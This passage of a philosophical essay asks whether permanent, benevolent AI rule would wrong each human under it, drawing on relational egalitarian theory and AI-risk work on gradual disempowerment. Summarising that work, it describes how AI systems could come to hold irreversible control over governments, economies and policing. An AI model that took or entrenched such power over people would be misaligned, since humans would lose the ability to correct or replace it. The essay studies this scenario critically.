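# Equal standing and human subordination to AI

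## What would it mean for humans to live well beneath AI?

Human subordination to artificial intelligence is a hypothetical condition in which AI systems have lasting authority over people. Discussions of it usually focus on versions that end in extinction, poverty or cruelty. Another question is whether permanent rule by AI systems would wrong each person under it even if everyone were safe, healthy and rich.

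Most of the ideas relevant to this question come from political philosophers' long-running arguments about human hierarchies, such as castes and aristocracies. Relational egalitarianism is the view that equality is fundamentally about how people stand to one another, not how a society divides its goods. Republicanism, in the philosophical sense, is the view that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even if that power goes unused. Philosophers also study dignity and respect, including what it takes to treat a human being as a person. All of these ideas were developed for relations between humans, so they may or may not apply to AI rulers.

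### The base case

Take a woman called Marta, born some decades after AI systems took over public affairs. She can expect to live past a hundred in good health. She receives an income whether or not she works, but she restores furniture three days a week because she likes it. Crime is rare. She says what she thinks, worships as she pleases and married the person she wanted to.

In one imagined society, AI systems decide all public matters, including taxes, criminal law, court rulings, where cities may grow, which diseases get research, and whether there is an army. Marta, who lives there, can tell them what she wants, and they often oblige, though nothing compels them to. No vote, strike, lawsuit or uprising could remove them or overturn a decision they meant to keep. No territory lies outside their rule, and Marta's grandchildren will live under it too.

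In the base case, humans live long, safe and prosperous lives, but AI systems make every major public decision, and humans can neither reverse this arrangement nor leave it. The case deliberately stipulates that the AI systems will never abuse their power. Someone who finds Marta's situation alarming may be thinking that rulers with so much power would sooner or later abuse it, which would be an excellent reason for alarm in any real case. Here, any objection has to rest on something else.

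The description leaves open what the rulers are and how they came to rule. Both matter, because a complaint is normally addressed to someone and some complaints are about the rulers' attitude.

In the variant closest to an aristocracy, the rulers are AI persons. They are conscious, have projects and interests of their own, and can respect Marta or look down on her.

In another case, the ruler is a system with no experience. It ranks the available options by some criterion and carries out the top one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI could cause permanent catastrophe, stress that such consequential behaviour needs no consciousness, since an optimisation procedure can rank actions without anything like human motivation. Marta depends on this system as completely as she would on AI persons, but it cannot despise her.

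In the remaining variant, AI comes to rule as people hand over one decision after another, without anyone choosing the overall result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this scenario in detail. It starts from the claim that economies and states have served people tolerably well because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the scenario, AI comes to do those jobs better. A firm that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers outcompetes one that waits for human approval. As AI comes to produce most output, governments draw their revenue from it and depend less on their citizens, much as oil-rich states already do. Human police officers can refuse an order, but automated forces remove that check and can head off unrest before it starts. Elections continue, but legislators ask AI systems what to pass, how to draft it and what the existing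 law means. The obvious remedy is for the state to support everyone out of AI-generated wealth, but this would give it economic leverage over them.

Two later papers describe where the same process ends. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, and treats the loss of that capacity as the cumulative result of many local delegations, often rational ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) adds that the loss becomes harder to reverse, because every time a decision bypasses humans, their institutions lose some of the expertise they would need to contest the next one. Eventually people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer hold the power. This process could leave humans ruled by either AI persons or a system without experience.

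### A distinct outcome, and a hypothetical one

Researchers on AI risk have begun to treat situations like Marta's, in which people lose influence but not prosperity, as a distinct kind of outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a condition in which people live well but lose influence. In the economy, people stay rich in absolute terms, through ownership of capital or public transfers, while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In government, crime and corruption fall and services improve, but citizens lose any real influence over policy. For culture, they draw a comparison with many Indigenous peoples of North America, who now make more elaborate traditional art than before and circulate it more widely, yet whose cultures remain marginal within the states that surround them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs,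 for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect the milder condition to last, and warn that disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. In the base case, relative disempowerment reaches its limit and, by stipulation, stays there.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw the line more formally. They describe a possible future by three features,

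(*S*_bio, *C*_civ, *H*_agency),

standing for biological survival, civilizational capacity, and meaningful human agency, with the last running from 0 (no effective influence) to 1 (strong influence). In the base case the first two are high and *H*_agency is at or near 0. That is not yet enough for what they call permanent human disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic means of getting their influence back. Someone who delegates a decision and can still reclaim it is not disempowered in this sense. The notation is a way of keeping three things apart and no more than that; the paper supplies no scale for measuring agency, and it concedes that calling the loss existential takes a judgment about which forms of influence matter.

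No society lives in the base case, and nobody has shown that one will. Sienicki and Sienicki place permanent outcomes furthest from direct evidence, after observable mechanisms and plausible extrapolations from them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in how people use chatbots now, such as acting on a distorted picture of reality or on values that are not authentically their own, and treats the gradual scenario as more permanent and structural. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is sceptical of the gradual scenario because, on his reading, accounts of it include the feedback that speeds disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition and open conflict. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and argue that automated policing would blunt it, but they say much less about how people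 might fight back earlier, while they still could.

All this bears more on how likely the base case is than on whether it would wrong anyone. Similarly, we can ask whether a kind king wrongs his subjects without knowing how common kind kings are.

### Why a measure of welfare registers no loss

Utilitarianism holds that a just society produces the largest sum of well-being, with everyone's well-being given the same weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) illustrates a common worry about this view by comparing two societies. In the first, Anna has 1 unit of utility and Bob has 100. In the second, each has 20. The totals are 101 and 40, so a utilitarian prefers the first society, even though Anna has almost nothing in it. John Rawls objected that such sums ignore the separateness of persons, because they let one person's gain make up for another's loss.

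That objection does not apply to the base case. Suppose Marta's life would score 60 in a society that governed itself and scores 90 under AI rule, and that everyone else's score rises too. The total, the average and the lowest score all go up, and the gaps between people may narrow. No way of combining the scores will show that someone has lost, because no one's score has fallen.

One could include a say in public decisions in the measure of how well a life goes, which would lower Marta's 90 somewhat. But enough extra health or leisure could make up the difference, and the adjustment assumes, without explaining why, that it is bad for Marta to lack a say she would have used to get results no better than these. Rawls himself included powers, opportunities and a sense of one's own worth alongside income in his list of the goods that justice distributes, and he ranked political liberties ahead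 of economic gains.

When human welfare is secure, as in the base case, an objection to subordination cannot rest on mistreatment. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that enslaved people were better off under a master who took responsibility for them. Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved, answered by describing the murders, rapes and beatings. His answer was devastating because the claim of benevolence was a lie. Ottobah Cugoano, also formerly enslaved, had argued in 1787 that all human beings have a right to be their own masters. Only this kind of argument is available against the base case, because it does not depend on proof of cruelty.

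### What an individual complaint is

An individual complaint is an objection that a person can make on her own behalf. T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, develops the idea most fully. Roughly, it holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection that any one person living under it has with the strongest objection that any one person would have to the alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, if a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden someone else more, I cannot reasonably reject it. Because objections are compared person by person, many people's small objections cannot be added together to outweigh one person's large one.

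In *Improving Scanlon's contractualism*, Parfit (2021) distinguishes two limits in this scheme. The Individualist Restriction confines objections to a principle's implications for single individuals, and the Impersonalist Restriction rules out appeals to the goodness or badness of outcomes as such. Parfit wanted to drop both. He may have been right about morality as a whole, but we need both limits to ask whether AI rule wrongs *each person*, and they exclude many objections. When Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, they describe a loss to humanity, or to the value of the future. Marta may grieve over that loss, but she cannot present it as something done to her.

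Contractualism is useful here because it lets a person object on grounds other than her own welfare. Darwall observes in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that, for Scanlon, well-being matters because a person could reasonably reject a way of reasoning that gave hers no weight, which leaves room for other grounds of rejection. The encyclopedia's example is a lawn that stays healthy as long as nine people in ten keep off it. A rule lets only the members of a privileged racial minority walk on the grass. Someone outside the minority may reject the rule even if she would rather that nobody walked there, an outcome that would not give her access either. She objects to the use of race as a reason for treating her differently. So, at least among humans, a complaint need not rest on a shortfall in welfare.

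Marta's complaint may be outweighed by other people's. If ending AI rule would bring back a disease that could kill her neighbours, they would have complaints against ending it, and theirs might be stronger.

### Moral status, social standing and two kinds of equality

When people say that AI rule would make humans "second-class", they may mean that humans would have lower moral status or that they would have lower social standing. Moral status is how much a being's interests and claims matter morally for its own sake. Social standing is a person's place in their society's relations of power, authority and regard. Regard includes respect, courtesy and a willingness to serve someone's interests. A hospital's cleaner and its director have the same moral status, so if they arrive in the emergency room with the same injury, they have the same claim to treatment. The director still has higher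 social standing, which includes the authority to set the cleaner's hours.

A being can have high moral status and very little authority. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being with full moral status has an extremely strong claim not to be killed, experimented on or made to suffer, and on some views also strong claims to aid and fair treatment. A seven-year-old has all these claims, and her parents still decide when she goes to bed. Marta's rulers might likewise protect her life as scrupulously as any human government ever has, help her generously and treat her fairly, while she had no authority over them. She would then have moral status without standing. Standing without moral status is also possible, since a ruling system with no experience might command everyone and yet, on many views, have no interests that could matter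 for its own sake.

People have distributive equality when they have equal amounts of some good, such as income, opportunity or welfare. They have relational equality when they relate to one another as equals, without superiors or inferiors. Suppose two sisters inherit a farm and split the profits evenly, but their father's will lets the elder make every decision about it for life. The sisters have distributive equality in the profits but lack relational equality in running the farm. In the base case, all humans might have the same income and none need rank above another, so any inequality of standing would be between humans and their AI rulers.

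Status harm is the setback a person suffers in having a lower standing, apart from its material effects. For example, a restaurant might serve two customers the same meal at the same price, but ask one of them to use the back door because of his accent. Even without the inconvenience of the extra steps, he still seems to suffer a setback. He may feel hurt, or he may have stopped minding years ago, and philosophers disagree about whether a setback that nobody feels is a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea Sangiovanni thinks that being treated as an inferior is especially harmful to human beings, and that this gives us strong reason to oppose hierarchy without first proving that all humans have equal worth.

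The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2024), introducing his book *The Pecking Order*, argues that there is a distinctive objection to being set beneath another person, which neither the fair distribution of goods nor the protection of natural rights can capture. His test case, as Wilson (2024) describes it in a review of the book, is an ideal state that satisfies every claim people have on others to improve their situation and uses force only as a justified defence. Most of us would still feel that such a state owed us a justification. Kolodny's explanation is that the state places some people above the rest.

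Marta lives under something very like that state, except that those above her are AIs rather than people. She has no claim to better medicine or a higher income, and nobody has used violence against her. What, if anything, can one well-off person in the base case object to on her own behalf?

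## Why do relational egalitarians object to hierarchy even when everyone is well off?

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers who defended equality argued mostly about what people should have equal amounts of, such as resources, welfare or opportunities for welfare. Many accepted luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for undeserved bad luck but need not rescue them from the foreseeable results of their own choices. On this view, society owes compensation to someone born blind but not to someone who gambles away his savings.

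A luck egalitarian might find little wrong with the base case, because Marta is healthy and rich, and her rulers could compensate anyone less fortunate. Even if being born under AI rule were itself bad luck, the rulers might make up for it with a larger income. Relational egalitarians developed their view largely in reaction to this way of thinking.

### Anderson's attack on luck egalitarianism

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, argued that luck egalitarians fail the basic test for any egalitarian theory, which is to express equal respect and concern for all citizens. On the strictest version of their theory, paramedics may leave an uninsured driver to die by the road if they learn that his careless turn caused the crash. Most luck egalitarians reject this and would make insurance compulsory, on the grounds that some people are too imprudent to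 protect themselves. Anderson thought this was hardly more respectful. She accepted seat-belt laws, which take away very little liberty, but thought that when a law takes away a lot, the state owes its citizens a better explanation than that it knows their interests best. This matters for the base case, because the obvious justification for AI rule is that the AI systems do know best.

The people whom luck egalitarians would help have a different grievance. Anderson imagined a State Equality Board that sends them cheques with a letter explaining why they qualify. The Board tells the untalented that they have little to offer but that productive people will share with them anyway, and it advises the ugly to console themselves with what they buy. Anyone with self-respect would find this insulting, and she thought self-respecting citizens would reject the scheme even if the government kept its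 reasons secret, because a scheme that helps people on the grounds that they are inferior rests on pity.

An AI government could send Marta a similar letter, saying that humans are not clever enough to run a modern society, so it will govern for them and provide everything they need. She might be just as insulted. But the Board's letters are offensive partly because the state should not grade its citizens' looks and talents, whereas competence is clearly relevant to who should govern. The argument from insult is therefore weaker against AI government, unless incompetence is a bad reason to deny someone a say in how they are governed.

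Anderson also discussed G. A. Cohen's objection to theories that measure people's shares by how satisfied they are. Such a theory implies that Tiny Tim should give up the money for his wheelchair if he is cheerful without it and the money would console a sullen Scrooge. She concluded more generally that private satisfaction cannot make up for public oppression. So if AI rule is oppressive, Marta's happiness is not enough to defend it. Whether it is oppressive depends on what oppression involves when nobody suffers any cruelty.

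### What democratic equality guarantees

Anderson thought that academic egalitarians had lost sight of what egalitarian movements fought for. Those movements opposed social orders that ranked human beings by worth and let people at the top command, exclude and despise those below. She therefore gave egalitarian justice a negative aim, to end oppression, and a positive aim, to create a community whose members relate to each other as equals. Under her theory, which she called democratic equality, two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify her actions by principles acceptable to the other, and both take it for granted that they will consult each other, without either having to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing.

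To live this way, people need certain capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something. A person needs food, shelter, medical care and freedom of thought to function as a human being. To take part in the economy as an equal, she needs an education, a free choice of occupation and fair value for her work. To function as a citizen, she needs free speech and association, access to public places and political rights. Democratic equality guarantees enough of each to stand as an equal, which doesn't always mean an equal amount. Being able to read one language might be enough, but each person needs as many votes as everyone else. The guarantee lasts a lifetime, and a person cannot sign it away, because other people's duty not to enslave her does not depend on what she wants.

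Marta has nearly all of this, but she lacks effective political rights. Anderson required that a remedy match the type of injustice it addresses, so more leisure or better medicine could not make up for the missing rights.

It is less clear who owes Marta these rights. Anderson argued that citizens owe one another the social conditions of freedom, because a democratic state is nothing more than its citizens acting together, and its fundamental aim is to secure their liberty. Under AI rule, citizens do not act together in this way, and Marta's neighbours cannot restore her political rights because they have lost their own. She would have to complain against the AI systems or the people who let them take over. Anderson's argument does not by itself show that either owes her a place in a democracy.

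### Scheffler's deliberative constraint

Scheffler's *What is Egalitarianism?* (2003) likewise opposes theories that treat equality as a matter of distribution. *The Practice of Equality* (Scheffler 2014) rejects the reply that relational equality is just an equal distribution of unusual goods, such as power and respect, and the base case helps to show why. If political power were one more good to share out, humans in the base case would have perfectly equal shares, since each of them has none, but that equality is no comfort to Marta. Anderson's *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, gives the example of workers whose bosses will not let them use the toilet during working hours. They would not be satisfied if the bosses had to wait too. A distributive theorist could count the AI systems among the recipients of power, which would make the shares very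 unequal. But then what matters is the relationship between those who hold power and those who live under it, as relational egalitarians claim.

Scheffler started from close personal relationships, such as a good marriage. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to move to another city for his job, and she wants to stay near a sick parent. If their interests are equally important, each should let the other's interests influence the decision as much as his or her own. In an egalitarian relationship, each person is disposed to let the other's strong interests constrain their joint decisions as much as his or her own equally important ones, and normally does so. These interests include needs, values and preferences. Scheffler called this the egalitarian deliberative constraint, and he thought something like it should also govern relations between members of a society.

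A benevolent AI ruler would not satisfy the constraint, however fairly it weighed Marta's interests, because it would make the decisions without her. Suppose a husband makes every decision himself but always gives his wife's interests exactly as much weight as his own. By Scheffler's standard this is not a marriage of equals, because both spouses have to act on the disposition, and the wife makes no decisions in which her husband's interests could count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that accounts modelled on friendship and marriage require equal power to shape the relationship, as well as equal weight for everyone's interests.

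The constraint should cover decisions that people ought to make together, even if they don't. If it covered only the decisions they actually share, the husband and Marta's rulers could escape it by never sharing any. Taxes, courts and wars are plausible examples of decisions that people who share a society ought to make together, but it is harder to say whether AI persons belong to that society. If they do, they owe Marta a share in its decisions; if not, they are outsiders who have taken over decisions that humans ought to make with one another. A system without experience has no interests to balance against Marta's, so only the complaint about outsiders could apply to it.

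### Command, esteem and standing

Anderson divides social hierarchies into three types. In a hierarchy of command, superiors can give orders to inferiors or limit their options without having to answer to them. In a hierarchy of esteem, people admire those at the top and hold those at the bottom in contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, people give more weight to the interests of some than to those of others. ("Standing" is narrower here than social standing, which covers all three.) In *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society*, Anderson (2024) replaces the term "command" with "power."

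The same groups usually rank highest in all three, but not always. Anderson points out in her essay for the SSRC that under coverture, the legal doctrine that put a married woman under her husband's authority, a woman who married into wealth could enjoy more esteem than any labourer and still be powerless against her husband. Ethnic Chinese communities in Indonesia and the Philippines have had high standing in the market because of their success in business, but have faced stigma for their ethnicity.

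Humans in the base case are at the bottom of a hierarchy of command. Anderson says that superiors in such a hierarchy order inferiors to serve them, restrict their liberty in other ways, and harm them. Marta's rulers need no service from her and do her no harm, but they decide what the law allows her to do, and she cannot hold them to account. She would still be at the bottom if no single ruler were in charge. Anderson argues that property owners, police officers and officials together dominate homeless people, although each may impose only a modest restriction. Similarly, if people handed decisions to AI systems one at a time, those systems could collectively end up with all the authority.

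Esteem depends more on what the rulers are like. AI persons might look down on humans, or they might admire human music and courage. A system without experience would do neither, but people could still come to despise themselves. Anderson notes that when a society considers a group incompetent, it tends to infantilise its members and dismiss their testimony. People who had watched AI systems outperform them for generations might start treating one another this way.

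A kind AI could hold all the power of command without creating a hierarchy of standing. It could count Marta's interests fully, or even put them ahead of its own, and it could also honour human achievements. Anderson would still consider this inequality of command serious. She calls state communist societies grossly inegalitarian however equally they distribute resources, because party leaders dominate everyone else. But those leaders were human, and most of them gave their subjects many other grounds for complaint, so the comparison does not settle whether command alone would wrong anyone.

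### Contempt that never shows

Suppose the AI persons who rule Marta privately believe that humans are inferior, but this never affects what they do. Relational egalitarians commonly hold that people relate as equals only if they both regard and treat one another as equals. On this view, the rulers' opinion of Marta would be unjust even if it made no difference to her life. Bengtson and Munch (2024) argue in *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe* that relational egalitarians have not justified the requirement that people regard one another as equals.

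Their test case is Connor, a white man who believes that Black people are morally inferior. After reading a complicated treatise on the subject, he cannot work out how one ought to treat inferior people, so his belief does not affect his deliberation or behaviour. When he meets Derek, who is Black, he walks past him as he would anyone else. Bengtson and Munch consider the reasons relational egalitarians have given for living as equals, and find that none explains why Connor is unjust. He satisfies Scheffler's constraint because he gives Derek's interests their full weight. He does not limit Derek's freedom, and his belief does not undermine Derek's self-respect because Derek cannot detect it. The belief is badly wrong, but people can be wrong about nuclear physics, for example, without being unjust. Walking past Derek does not express contempt either, since an unprejudiced stranger would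 have done the same.

Some might doubt that anyone could be like Connor for long, because real contempt tends to show in behaviour. Bengtson and Munch reply that people's beliefs and behaviour often don't match, and that separating regard from treatment requires an unusual case. They see three options for relational egalitarians: require only equal treatment, find a new argument for equal regard, or give regard less importance than they have so far.

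Marta's complaint would be simpler if equality required only equal treatment. A system without experience does not regard her as an equal, but neither does a lift, and that gives nobody a complaint against the lift. If treatment is what matters, she does not need to know whether her rulers have opinions about her. She can object that they impose laws on her that she has no part in making, which is true whichever kind of AI is in charge. She would still have to show that a system without experience can stand in a social relation to her.

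### Hierarchies an egalitarian can accept

Relational egalitarians do not oppose every inequality of power or esteem. In *Equality and Hierarchy*, Jonathan Wolff argues that some hierarchies between individuals are acceptable. We may admire one person's intelligence or singing more than another's, provided that admiration is all that follows. If John is a better doctor than Peter, a patient may prefer to see John, but should not defer to him about anything else.

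Hierarchies of status and reward need a stronger defence. Wolff takes his conditions for justifying them largely from T. M. Scanlon. Society must have a real need for positions with different powers or rewards. The selection procedure must be fair, and everyone must have had a genuine opportunity to develop the relevant talents. Wolff adds that the people selected must do the job well.

Marta's rulers govern superbly, and people may well need what they provide. But in the base case, no human can compete for their positions. The rulers could let humans apply and still win every time. If they were always the better candidates, Marta could not say that she lost because of an arbitrary fact about her, as a commoner can when an aristocrat is chosen ahead of him. Relational equality alone does not settle whether the rulers' greater minds could merit a higher place in this way.

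Wolff also worries about what he calls overspill. We may start by respecting John's medical judgment and end up giving him the best seat at a community event and putting too much weight on his political opinions. W. E. B. Du Bois proposed that a "talented tenth" should lead Black Americans to emancipation, and later feared that this elite would enrich itself instead. In the base case, overspill is complete because AI systems control medicine, the courts, taxes and the army. It is also permanent because nobody can replace Marta's rulers. When an official holds power only because he performs a useful function, we normally expect to be able to replace him if he stops performing it.

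Wolff takes seriously Simone Weil's suggestion that hierarchy is a "need of the soul". Weil, writing during the Second World War, meant devotion to superiors as symbols, and Wolff agrees that symbolic hierarchies do less damage than those that concentrate power. He would rather let aristocrats have the front pews in church than reserve universities for their children, and he prefers a lavish monarchy with an elected government to rule by an unelected party elite. Humans could come to resemble a constitutional monarch, keeping the ceremonies and the palace while AI systems ran the government. By Wolff's standard, this would leave the more serious inequality in place.

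But his realism does give defenders of AI rule an argument. According to social dominance theory in social psychology, every society that produces enough to support a group that does not work develops a hierarchy of groups, and attempts to abolish such hierarchies fail. Wolff notes that critics dispute the historical evidence, but he thinks the pattern is common enough that egalitarians should usually try to mitigate the worst hierarchies before trying to abolish them all. If AI rule had ended caste and class among humans, giving it up might bring them back. Marta would then have exchanged AI superiors for human ones, and some of her neighbours would have strong grounds to object.

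### Which reasons give Marta a complaint

Some objections to hierarchy concern its effects. Scheffler wrote in 2005 that inegalitarian societies limit freedom, undermine self-respect and corrupt human relationships. Anderson adds that power hierarchies often put narcissists at the top, and that unequal societies have more violence and worse health. Anyone who suffers such effects has an individual complaint. But the base case stipulates that most of them are absent, and the rest, such as damage to Marta's self-respect, may not occur. If she is confident and content, she cannot object on behalf of a more fragile person. *Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* (2023) adds that if living as equals were valuable only because it made people better off, as a vitamin pill is valuable only because it improves health, relational egalitarians would ultimately be concerned with welfare.

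Others think that a society of equals is better in itself, whatever it does for its members. Marta could agree, but this would not give her an individual complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the idea with the example of a carer who talks to an old woman as if she were a toddler. It argues that this would be an affront to morality even if the woman could not recognise the disrespect and it had no effect on her. That seems right, but a better explanation is that the carer has wronged the woman, and we do not need to suppose that the world is also worse in some impersonal way.

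The remaining reason to object is that hierarchy is unjust. On this account, people are moral equals and owe it to one another to live as equals, so anyone in an inferior position can object on her own behalf, even if her life is going well. *Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* argues that this is the most fundamental reason to be a relational egalitarian. It is also the reason Marta needs, because she does not have to show that she has suffered any further loss.

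However, equal worth does not obviously imply equal standing. Arneson (2014) accepts that all persons have equal dignity and worth, but argues that this has nothing to do with the value of any equal state of affairs we could bring about. He thinks people find equality valuable in itself partly because they confuse that idea with equal worth. His main target is the idea that people should be equally well off, but Marta's rulers could use the same argument. They might sincerely agree that she is worth as much as anyone, and point to the care they take of her as proof, but deny that her worth entitles her to a share in government.

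Relational egalitarians can answer that treating someone as an equal includes letting her share in the decisions that govern her life. But *Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* identifies a dilemma: the more widely people accept the requirement to live as equals, the less guidance it gives about particular cases. Almost everyone agrees that we should treat people as equals, but far fewer would agree that this forbids a kind and competent ruler, so that prohibition needs its own argument. Kolodny's argument is that each person has a claim not to be set beneath another.

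## Does each person have a claim against being ranked below another?

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny starts with two kinds of claim that most political philosophers accept, points to common political convictions that neither can explain, and proposes a third kind that would explain them. If Marta has a claim on her doctor, in Kolodny's sense, the doctor has an especially strong reason to do what she claims, and she can usually complain if he doesn't.

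A claim to improvement is a claim that others make one's situation better, as long as this is fair to everyone else and does not burden them too much. It covers material goods, physical safety and job opportunities. As Valliere (2025) explains in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, a dissertation on Kolodny's theory, others only have to put these goods within reach and may leave each person to take them. A right against invasion limits what others may do to one's body, and perhaps to one's property.

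If people had only these two kinds of claim on each other, Marta would have little complaint against AI rule.

### What the two familiar claims leave out

Kolodny's main example is his ideal state, which still seems to owe its subjects a justification. As Sharp (2023) reports in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of the book, Kolodny thinks we would demand the same justification from a state that used no force, so force can't be what explains the demand. In a country whose people obeyed every official out of habit, without police or prisons, the officials would still decide how everyone else lived, and one could still ask what entitled them to. Kolodny concludes that the complaint is about the state's hierarchical structure, since the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

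He finds the same pattern in many other convictions, including the beliefs that officials should not be corrupt, that governments should not fine people for their religion, and that everyone should have an equal say. Kolodny (2025) gives a particularly clear case in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a set of replies to critics. Suppose a country punishes assaults on white people more severely, and with stronger condemnation, than assaults on Black people, but the two penalties deter attackers equally well. Black citizens are then exactly as safe as white ones, so the law gives them no less protection, but they still have a serious complaint.

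Kolodny conjectures that these convictions rest on claims against inferiority, which are claims not to be placed below another person in a social hierarchy.

### Power, authority and regard

On this account, a social hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard. One person has power over another when he can affect what happens to her or what options she has. He has authority over her when she generally obeys his commands, whether or not he has any right to give them. A landlord who can evict a tenant has power over her, and a sergeant whose soldiers obey him has authority over them. Regard is favourable treatment, such as respect or courtesy.

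Some inequalities of regard, such as admiration for a good singer, are harmless because people merit them. But Valliere notes that Kolodny distinguishes esteem for someone's qualities from consideration for her as a person, which nobody can earn more of because everyone merits it simply by being a person. Unequal consideration can be objectionable even if everyone gets enough. If AI judges treated damage to an AI person as a more serious crime than the same damage to a human, Marta could make the same objection as the Black citizens in Kolodny's example, no matter how safe she was.

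Inequality of power can take the form of bondage or caste. In bondage, a master has power over a slave. In caste, a person may have no individual master, but members of the higher caste have more power over other people in their society than she does. Kolodny gives the example of a society in which drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers but never to Black ones. Refusing a Black hitchhiker a lift does not interfere with her choices, so no driver is her master, but the custom still ranks her below white hitchhikers.

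This distinction matters if people handed over decisions to AI systems one at a time. Icardi, in *Relations of Inferiority*, challenges Kolodny with cases in which someone seems inferior although no superior can be identified. Kolodny replies that caste covers such cases, because each member of the higher caste counts as a superior. So Marta could be inferior to a whole class of AI persons even if none of them ruled her alone. But if each AI system had only a little power and no higher rank than she did, she would merely be living under arrangements that nobody controlled. Kolodny doubts that this alone could amount to domination, since otherwise everyone would be dominated by social norms.

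Kolodny thinks that worries about living under someone else's power are really worries about inferiority, while republicans trace them to domination. Pettit (2026) compares domination with subordination in *Domination and Subordination*.

### Why a better life does not answer the claim

The claim belongs to individuals. Kolodny holds that if there is an objection to a social structure, some individual must ultimately be able to make it on her own behalf. He also thinks that people have claims against inferiority from birth, whatever their society. Marta's grandchildren would therefore each have their own claim, even though they had never lost any political power. Marta could not waive it for them by accepting AI rule herself.

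The claim is also comparative. Being ranked below someone is objectionable because of where the other person stands, whereas torture is wrong however many other people are being tortured. If Marta's income doubled, she would be better off but no closer to her rulers in power or authority. For the same reason, she would keep her claim if her life under AI rule scored 90 instead of 60, though the extra 30 points might give her a reason to put up with her position.

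Kolodny does not think the claim depends on any prospect of friendship or fellow citizenship. He says that freedom from having a master is purely negative, and that a solitary hermit has it completely. Scheffler's view left Marta with a difficulty, because AI persons might not belong to her society and so might not owe her a share in its decisions. On Kolodny's view, she can object that they are above her even if they don't belong to her society.

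Wilson thinks this leaves something out. We are vulnerable to one another, so we need assurance that others will not try to subordinate us, and relationships between equals provide it. He suspects people have claims to such relationships in their own right. That seems plausible among humans, but it adds little in the base case, where the rulers are certain never to abuse their power. Marta might want to be told that they never will, but she would not need a share in government to be safe.

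### Limits on what rulers can do

Most of us accept some superiors, such as a teacher who decides what her pupils read or a flight attendant who can order passengers to sit down. Kolodny explains this by tempering factors, which make an inequality of power, authority or regard less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. His book lists many of them, and in his 2025 replies he sorts the most important into those that reduce the amount of inequality and those that make it less personal.

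Kolodny says that only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other, so whether an AI can be anyone's superior is a further problem. Suppose for now that Marta's rulers can be superiors.

An inequality is less serious if it arises in a chance encounter, holds only in certain places and roles, or covers only a few kinds of command. AI rule is permanent, so it doesn't meet the first condition. It is less clear whether it meets the other two. Marta's rulers don't tell her whom to marry or which furniture to restore. According to Valliere, Kolodny thinks authority is particularly easy to accept if it regulates only the means people use and leaves them to set their own goals. By that standard, her rulers do better than many elected governments.

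However, the test concerns what superiors *can* do or command. If the rulers merely choose to stay out of Marta's marriage, their power is as broad as ever, but it would be narrower if they were built so that they couldn't interfere in marriages. An AI ruler could in principle have limits more reliable than any constitution, because human officials can always ignore a constitution. But a ruler with enough such limits could no longer make every major public decision, so it would no longer be the ruler in the base case.

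Sharp suggests another way to shrink the inequality, which is to divide power among many offices so that each holder has less. Under AI rule, separate systems could run the courts, taxes and the army. Whether this would help depends on how separate the systems were, because a thousand copies of one system that all reached the same conclusions would not divide power as a thousand humans who disagree do.

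Kolodny also thinks being subordinate is less objectionable if people can leave their superior without losing much. But they must be able to escape the whole relationship, not just swap one superior for another. He cites Marx's point that a worker can leave his employer but cannot escape the class of employers. By definition, nobody in the base case can leave AI rule.

A defender of AI rule might answer that nobody can escape human government either. Sharp, replying to Kolodny, argues that escape depends partly on how we design institutions, because open borders would let people leave their particular rulers even if they had to live under some state. AI rulers could likewise divide the world into provinces under different systems and let Marta choose among them. By Sharp's reasoning, this choice would matter to some extent. But none of the provinces would give her a share in ruling, which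 people gain when they leave a dictatorship for a democracy.

Another factor is whether the two parties are equals in some other recognised relationship. A flight attendant and a passenger are fellow citizens once they leave the plane, so an order to sit down does not make the passenger an inferior overall. Marta and an AI person might likewise play chess as equals or sing in the same choir. But Kolodny regards citizenship as a person's most fundamental standing in society, because the state regulates every other relationship, so belonging to the same choir would not offset Marta's subordination as shared citizenship offsets the passenger's. If her ruler is a system without experience, it is hard to think of any relationship in which they could be equals.

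### Taking the person out of power

AI rulers have their best chance with the factors that make power less personal. Kolodny reasons that if you are subject to another person's superior power, nothing can change that, but your situation can come close to what it would be if you were not. It does so if the power serves reasons that anyone would have, such as the public interest, and its holder uses no more discretion than those reasons require.

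The former condition, which he calls Impersonal Justification, excludes reasons that come from the ruler's own interests, projects or relationships. Human officials break it when they give contracts to their brothers or build airports in their home towns. A system without conscious experience has no relatives, home town or ambitions to favour, though its criterion might still favour the company that built it. AI persons would have projects and would have to keep them out of government. For example, an AI person who loved astronomy should not build telescopes with money that hospitals needed.

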